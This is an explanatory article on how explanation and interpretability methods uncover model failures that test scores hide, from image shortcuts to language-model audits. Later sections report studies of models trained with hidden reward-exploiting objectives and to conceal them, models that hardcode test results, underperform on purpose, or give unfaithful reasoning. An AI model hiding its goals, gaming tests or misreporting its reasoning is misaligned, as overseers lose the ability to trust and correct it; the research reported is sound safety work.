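None of these steps shows that B should not use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" for that judgement. An engineer who sees a bright spot near the edge of an X-ray may not know whether it is a hospital's metal label or a pacemaker. If it is a pacemaker and the task is to detect heart disease, a cardiologist might want the model to use it.

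People also use judgement at earlier stages, when they choose the patches for LIME, the baseline for integrated gradients, the example pictures for a concept and the name for a cluster. Those choices affect what the evaluator learns about the model, whereas calling a signal spurious is a claim about the task.

Even when everyone agrees that a signal is spurious, it may not be clear what to do about it. Suppose a third model has B's weights swapped, so that the opacity counts for 3 and the tag for 1. Its heatmap for a tagged, sick patient would show some relevance on the tag. But in all four rows of the table its answer matches the opacity, and its spurious score is 0. The tag can change the answer only when the opacity is of intermediate strength. With an opacity of 0.3, for example, the model's score is 0.4 with a tag and -0.6 without one. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many patients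 have such faint opacities, and on whether those are the early cases that the hospital most wants to catch.

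## Which failures have explanations revealed that test scores hid?

Researchers have found shortcuts behind good test scores in image classifiers, medical models, game-playing agents and models trained without labels. Sometimes a heatmap was the first sign of a problem, but at other times researchers already had a suspicion, or a bad result from another hospital, and the heatmap only illustrated it. Whether explanations are worth the effort depends partly on whether they were the first sign of the flaw, and on whether a test on data from elsewhere would have exposed it too.

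### Marks left by data collection

The best-known case involves photographs of horses from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, such as "horse" and "boat", that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that classifies a picture using statistics computed on small patches of it. The other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection. Their average precision on horses (a summary of precision at every level of recall) was almost the same, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

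Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider as relevant for the network. For the Fisher vector model, they highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner of some pictures. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's answer changed to "horse".

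In this case, the explanation came first. Testing on horse pictures without tags would presumably have lowered the Fisher vector model's score, though Lapuschkin and colleagues did not measure this, and only one in five horse pictures had a tag. Besides the clusters for the tag, SpRAy (the method that groups similar heatmaps) found one cluster in which the model relied on the horse and rider and another in which it relied on hurdles and other riding equipment. A new test set of horses standing in fields would have removed both the tags and the hurdles, so the cause of a lower score would have been hard to guess.

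The neural network also used a shortcut. It only accepts square pictures, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing. SpRAy revealed the flaw because the aeroplane heatmaps fell into unusually distinct clusters. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. An outside test set might well have missed this flaw, since aeroplane photographs from any source would get blue borders if padded the same way.

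X-ray collections from early in the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar problem on a larger scale. Few X-rays of infected patients were available, so developers often combined a new collection of these with an older collection from other patients. Anything that distinguished the two collections then also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied explanation methods to recent COVID-19 detectors and concluded that they relied on such differences instead of signs of disease. The detectors looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that passing a test on outside data is not enough, because a shortcut can keep working at a new hospital, for instance if the staff there label their COVID-19 scans in the same way.

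In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues recreated this situation with a foundation model, a large model whose internal representations other developers reuse for their own tasks. (The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025.) The model, PubMedCLIP, had learned from medical images and their captions, without diagnostic labels. The researchers combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 from a newer collection on the website GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. A small classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2%, and it raised false alarms for 10 of the 25 GitHub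 patients without COVID-19 in the test set (40%).

To look for the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar by assigning relevance to pairs of features, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. BiLRP required neither the images' sources nor their diagnoses. An evaluator who knew the sources could have detected a problem by splitting the accuracy by source, but this would not have pointed to the text.

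They tested the effect of text more directly on CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives. On two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that part of the similarity came from a logo in the corner. The researchers then added a logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, so that it no longer helped to tell them apart. The accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while accuracy hardly changed for classifiers based on SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two models that learn from images without captions. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. This is strong evidence that CLIP's representations carried the shortcut, although earlier work had already found ordinary classifiers relying on logos to recognize garbage trucks.

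### Shortcuts in network traffic

Data collection can leave marks in data that people can't inspect by eye. Companies use classifiers to identify which app or malware produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. The content is unreadable, so the classifiers rely on features such as timing and packet headers, which contain addresses and other technical fields. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that large pre-trained models had recognised mobile apps by timestamps in the headers. Using timestamps worked within a dataset, but it fails when a device randomises them or turns them off.

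One earlier tool, Trustee, looks for such shortcuts by training a simpler model to imitate the classifier and then inspecting the simpler model. Wang and colleagues object that the result depends on the classifier and on the explanation method. Their own tool, BiasSeeker, which they tried on 19 public datasets, doesn't explain a model at all. It ranks every field in the raw data by how closely it is associated with the label, using adjusted mutual information:

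$$\text{AMI}(X, Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

$I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing the field $X$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. $\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]$ is the value expected by chance, and $H$ is the initial uncertainty about $X$ or $Y$. The result is about 0 for an irrelevant field and 1 for a field that matches the label exactly. A person then decides which of the highest-scoring fields have no meaningful connection with the task.

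For the 1,000 X-rays used to compare models A and B, the hospital tag has an AMI of about 0.68 and the opacity has an AMI of 1. These values describe the images, so they are the same for both models. A high AMI shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular model uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore also blank out or transform the suspicious fields and measure how a classifier's performance changes.

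The ranking can also miss shortcuts, although Wang and colleagues argue that these should appear near the top of the list because a model can exploit a field only if it is associated with the label. Two fields can predict the label jointly even if neither does so alone, and a weakly associated field might be far down the list.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies a similar approach to COVID-19 X-rays. Its "detectives" are networks that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. As with BiasSeeker, a separate test is needed to show whether a given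 model relies on these shortcuts.

### Hospitals as confounders

The hospital where someone has an X-ray can be informative about their health, whereas a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses. Some hospitals treat sicker people, and a hospital's equipment and procedures also affect how the image looks. A factor like this, linked to both the input and the label, is a confounder.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues mention in connection with metal tokens. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

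AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, without looking at any X-rays, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from the NIH.

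The same network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It was therefore worse at telling sick from healthy patients within one hospital than the 0.931 suggested, and its result in Indiana was roughly in line with those two scores. The fall looks worse when measured by false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that recall was at least 0.95. The network then flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the Indiana figures are rough.

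The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues controlled how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
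|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better a network did at the original hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. An evaluator who chose by the usual test score, measured at the original hospitals, would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana.

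The heatmaps in this study explain a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because about 36 of the 49 regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Delzer and Bender say that the pneumonia model based its predictions on hospital markers. The evidence for this is indirect, but the experiment with the five datasets makes it convincing. The outside test revealed the failure, and the heatmaps then showed one way a network could identify a hospital.

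Performance fell significantly in only three of the study's five comparisons with outside hospitals. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from their own hospital, though Indiana had so few cases that the test could have missed a moderate fall. Confounders can also exist within one hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues realised this only when they looked through the images themselves.

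### Treatment effects mistaken for low risk

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that sent them home based on this prediction would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

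The project decided against using the neural networks, which had probably learned the same thing. Nobody had explained the networks. The warning came from a different model, trained on the same data, that people could read directly. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate transparent model, which adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features. The effect of asthma appeared again, and an expert could see and correct it.

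Testing the model at another hospital would probably not have exposed the mistake, because patients with asthma get extra care there too. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but its predictions were wrong as a guide to who needed treatment. No score computed from past outcomes could show that.

Zech and colleagues mention a related danger with pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, and many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show patients who already have one. A network could learn to recognise the drain, which is easier to see than the pneumothorax, and miss patients not yet treated. Unlike the metal token, the drain would be a reliable cue at almost every hospital. An evaluator would have to compute recall separately for patients without drains to expose the problem.

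### Background in place of the object

The Fisher vector model that relied on copyright tags to recognize horses also used water to recognize boats. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that its heatmaps for boats were brightest along the bottom of the picture, while the boats themselves sometimes counted against "boat" because they hid the water. The model classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". For the neural network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence of a boat.

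They also measured reliance on the background across the whole collection, which comes with a box drawn around every object:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside the box}}$$

The ratio was especially high for the Fisher vector model on boats, even though boats were among its better categories (70.88% average precision). So a high score did not mean the model was recognising the object. But the ratio can't show whether the background is a fair clue, because that depends on the task.

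Foundation models can pass on this kind of problem to many other systems. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to examine how CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins represent pictures of fish. For pairs of pictures that also contained people, all three models based the similarity on the people and responded little to the fish. SimCLR and BarlowTwins probably do this because they are trained to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match them.

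The researchers then tested classifiers for 16 kinds of fish using only pictures with people in them, and balanced the classes so that the presence of a person no longer helped. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained with labels also fell, from 86.2% to 84.2%, so some of the drop may be because the pictures were harder, but the drop with BarlowTwins was nearly four times as large.

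### Flaws in the model or the scoring

Some failures have causes other than a misleading pattern in the data. An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples and scores an input higher the more it differs from them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with annotations of where the anomalies were and found that every model it studied relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases.

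Kauffmann and colleagues looked at a simple detector for manufacturing defects, D2Neighbors, which scores a photograph $x$ by its distance to the most similar photographs $u_j$ of flawless products:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2$$

The detector's score is based on a distance that adds up squared differences over all pixels, so tiny variations in the background raise it as well as real defects. The detector still did surprisingly well on the five product categories studied, including pills and toothbrushes, with an average F1 of 0.92. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed most of the relevance on the defects but some on the background. The researchers then extended LRP to separate the contributions of coarse and fine detail, and found that the background's share came mostly from very fine detail.

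This led the researchers to predict that the detector would do worse if something smoothed the images. They switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removes the jagged fine detail. F1 fell to 0.80 and recall fell from 0.96 to 0.74, meaning that the detector missed 26% of defective products instead of 4%. With a slight blur added in front of the detector, F1 was 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one. In this case, the explanation came first and suggested what to test. New photographs from another factory would not have revealed the problem if that factory had used the old shrinking method.

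Game-playing agents can score well in ways the designers didn't intend. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that played the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers, the small bats that keep the ball in play. The researchers watched the games and found that the agent controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table. It passed the ball over one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another switch and scored there indefinitely. A real table would end the turn after a few strong nudges, but the agent had learned how much nudging the game allowed.

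Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that just watching the agent play would not easily have revealed that it ignored the flippers. More games of the same kind would only have confirmed its high score, but a count of its button presses might have revealed the problem. It's debatable whether this was a failure, because the agent did what its training rewarded.

The same researchers used heatmaps to follow how agents learned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. They compared the relevance of each object with that of an average area of the screen of the same size. The ball became important first, then the paddle. Later the relevance shifted to the edges of the wall, where the agents had learned to dig a tunnel so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. Here the explanation supported the good score by linking it to a sensible strategy. Gradient-based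 heatmaps of the same agents showed nothing at the tunnel.

Even these agents had a weakness that didn't show up in the score. After losing a ball late in the game, an agent could get stuck holding the paddle against the side of the screen and never launch the next ball. During normal play the agent made a random move 10% of the time, and one of these moves eventually restarted the game. The fault became obvious when the researchers turned off the random moves. The heatmaps showed that the agent had lost track of its paddle, which was half hidden at the edge of the screen.

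### Wolves and snow

In another famous example, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues built in this flaw deliberately to test whether people would notice it, so it was not a discovery. They trained the classifier on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

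"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, showed 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning ten answers from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

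The change is large, but nearly half the students had already suspected the snow without any explanation, helped by two well-chosen mistakes. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The flaw was very easy to see, because the classifier's predictions matched the presence of snow almost perfectly and snow is easy to recognise in a heatmap.

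Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a flaw that nobody had planted. The "20 newsgroups" collection contains old online discussions, and classifiers can tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by authors' names and other details in the headers. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and another after removing many of the misleading words. The first did better on the collection's own test set, with 94.0% accuracy against 88.6%. But on a new set of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would give 50%, the first was right only 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%.

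People recruited online, without expertise in machine learning, could mostly pick the better of two classifiers when they saw explanations for both. In an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people had examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing its serious problems. This suggests that explanations can help people notice problems they miss when they look only at errors. But Ribeiro and colleagues already knew about the flaw, and their outside test set exposed it without explanations.

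### Why the cases give no rate of detection

Nearly all published cases are successes. Researchers who apply a heatmap to a model and see nothing unusual have little to write about, whether the model is sound or the heatmap missed the problem. Twenty reported discoveries could come from 25 flawed models or from 2,000, so published cases can't establish the recall of explanation methods. Their precision is just as uncertain, because papers seldom report suspicious heatmaps that turned out to mean nothing. Controlled experiments with planted flaws can measure both, at least for the kinds of flaw researchers thought to plant.

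People checked the heatmaps for every category but overlooked the blue borders on the aeroplane pictures. Such misses are rarely recorded, and this one was only because SpRAy later found the borders. A flaw that every method missed would not appear in the literature.

The flaws that do appear may also be unusually easy to find. A person can recognise copyright tags, printed text, logos, water and snow at a glance once a heatmap highlights them. The detector that relied on fine image detail had no such visible cue, and finding the cause required an explanation method adapted to that kind of signal.

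## What do explanations show about language models?

Most of the models in the earlier cases gave one short answer per input, such as "horse" or "pneumonia". A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next and adds one to the text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 choices. Evaluators usually reduce these choices to one number, such as the share of questions with a correct final answer or the share of programs that pass their tests.

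We can infer less from a single score when answers are longer and there are more ways to reach them. A program can pass every test because it solves the problem or because it contains a list of the expected results. A model can answer most users frankly but flatter one small group, which would hardly affect its average rating. Lee and colleagues argue that such measures capture only "surface competence". Heatmaps are also impractical for long answers, because each one explains a single output token and a 500-token answer would need 500 of them. Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks, audited models with deliberately planted flaws, and checked models' own explanations against what demonstrably changed their answers.

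### Turning activations into readable features

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of activations, which every layer reads and updates. Neurons, the units that compute activations, typically respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network by examining them one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

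A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the sharing. It takes in $N$ activations, rewrites them as the strengths of $M$ features, where $M$ is larger than $N$, and reconstructs the activations from those features. A common version looks like this:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

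Here $x$ is the list of activations, $f$ the list of feature strengths and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to 0. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to make the loss small. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many features or strong ones.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. "Texas" adds (1, 0) to the activations, "capital city" adds (0, 1) and "poem" adds (-1, -1). Each neuron responds to two of the concepts, so neither has a single meaning. If the activations are (2, 0), an autoencoder that has learned the three directions can reproduce them exactly in two ways: as "Texas" at strength 2, or as "Texas" at strength 3 with the other two concepts each at strength 1. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours "Texas"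 alone.

The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so a person or another language model has to read the passages on which each feature is most active and choose a label. As with clusters of heatmaps, the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

### From features to a path through the network

A list of active features shows what a network represents at some point in its computation, but not how it gets from there to an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show those steps. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, introduced the method on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

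1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. This substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, has sparse features like an autoencoder's, but its job is to stand in for the neurons' calculations. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt through the model and the substitute. Add "error nodes" for whatever the substitute gets wrong, and copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text.
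3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is a graph with features as its nodes.
4. Remove the nodes and links that matter little, and group related features by hand.
5. Suppress a group of features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the link between the two cities or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". But the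 graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using the two-step route and a memorised association at the same time.

The researchers also tried the method on a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that it had also represented. This supports the original answer by linking it to a sensible diagnosis. In another case, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether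 it was weighing possible diagnoses.

### Adding one way and explaining another

The best-known example is the sum 36 + 59, for which the graph contains two parallel paths. One path tracks the rough size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other tracks the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

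Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got this answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. Only the part of the model's explanation about 6 and 9 resembles what the researchers traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately, through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. If so, there is no particular reason for its explanations to match how it adds.

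The self-explanation is therefore plausible but not faithful. An arithmetic test can't show this, since both methods give 95. An unfaithful explanation would hardly matter to someone who only wants the sum, but it would to someone relying on a model's account of why it turned down a loan application.

Evidence for the last-digit path also comes from text other than sums. The same feature was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The list contained no request to add numbers, so this result would be hard to explain if the feature's label were wrong.

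A model's wrong account of its reasoning can also hide a more serious fault, such as working backwards from an answer the user suggested. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

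The researchers also varied the suggested answer, and the model's working consistently changed to arrive at it. When the problem used the square root of 64, which the model can calculate, the model always got 8, whatever the user suggested. Anyone can vary the suggestion without seeing inside the model, and this is enough to show that the working depends on the suggestion. The graph also shows how the suggestion affects the working. It doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

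### Where the internal tools fall short

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In the cosine example, they also had a clear guess about what they would find.

Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for the rhyme word were sometimes active before it began the line ending in that word, which suggests that it plans ahead. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

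Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because the features they find depend on the text used to train them. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web pages. An evaluator could therefore miss a rare kind of misconduct if nothing similar occurred in the autoencoder's training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise lists poor generalisation among the known weaknesses of these features, along with autoencoders finding readable features even in networks with random weights.

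Steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to change the model's behaviour, has also had uneven results. Lee and colleagues mention a success with Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on computer code. Strengthening its features for regular expressions (a notation for searching text) made a model better at problems that required them. But they also report that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs, and that steering can fail or have side effects. If suppressing a "flattery" feature also makes a model curt, forgetful or ungrammatical, we can learn little about flattery from the change in its answers.

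### Audits of models with a planted goal

An evaluator who finds no flaws in a model can't be sure that it has none. In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model, and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes such a game.

The flaw they planted concerned reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers during training. Reward models have biases that a model in training can exploit to get higher scores. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the training data included documents about a fictional study that described a list of such biases. Further training then taught the model to exploit some of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and penalised it for referring to the biases. As a result, it did not reveal its motives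 when asked. The model also became more likely to exploit biases on the list that it had not been trained to exploit, such as a supposed preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy for getting high scores from reward models, not just a few separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited a model found its hidden objective. It also cites a game in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify them.

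Lindsey and colleagues later examined the model with the planted goal, already knowing what the goal was. They found a feature that represented the biases from the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short messages when they were presented as a conversation with an AI assistant, but in only one when they were presented as plain text. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability that the model would add a rhyme after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

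Of 50 continuations of an answer to a question about top law schools, 42% included a reminder to call the emergency number 911 if the user witnessed a crime, and 56% included encouragement to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. This is strong evidence that several seemingly unrelated behaviours shared one internal cause.

The chocolate recommendation had a different cause. When the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, most of the support came from ordinary cooking features, and the path from the bias features was weak. Training had apparently created a direct habit of recommending chocolate in addition to the general strategy. An evaluator who saw only the outputs would count both the chocolate and the rhymes as exploiting a bias, but the two behaviors might need different remedies, because training the model out of recommending chocolate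 could leave the general strategy in place.

### Do internal tools beat questioning?

Four teams are too few to show which tools work best, and a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 flawed models, and had an AI agent do the auditing. The set covers 14 flaws, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The researchers planted each flaw by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and they used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes four versions of each flaw.

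The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. Some of the results, averaged over all 56 models, were:

| Extra tool | Audits that found the flaw |
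|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

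The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Without the helper model to generate varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. The tools that look inside the model clearly beat chat in only one of the four groups, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. There, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, against 40.2% for chat. In the groups with the stronger training against confessing, they did about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse than chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

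Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. An auditor that only chatted with one model found its bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. But with two of the prompting tools, the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 audits each, and with a tool that describes the model's internal activations in plain language, it found the bias in 14.

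An auditor can also miss a problem when the explanation contains a relevant clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The benchmark therefore measures how well a particular auditor uses a tool, and a more capable auditor might learn more from the same features.

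The scoring also favours tools that produce many suspicions, because an audit succeeds if one of ten guesses is right and wrong guesses aren't penalised. The figures therefore resemble recall, but precision would also matter in practice because someone has to investigate each suspicion. Steering models towards honesty did badly partly because it produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

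Planted flaws may also be unrepresentative of flaws that arise on their own, which could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's representations. This makes the internal tools' weak results more discouraging, since these models might have been an easy case.

### How often do models admit what influenced them?

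Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, unlike the account of the sum, which came afterwards. The chain of thought might therefore be a better guide to how the model reached its answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favours a certain option, and looked at whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. The idea is to count only those answers that the hint changed:

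$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions its influence in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. This rate is a form of recall because it measures the share of known influences that appear in the explanation.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives Chen and colleagues' overall rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of faithfulness. In another experiment, models trained with rewards exploited hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites the same study for a range of 1 to 20%, which presumably refers to particular settings rather than the overall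 averages.

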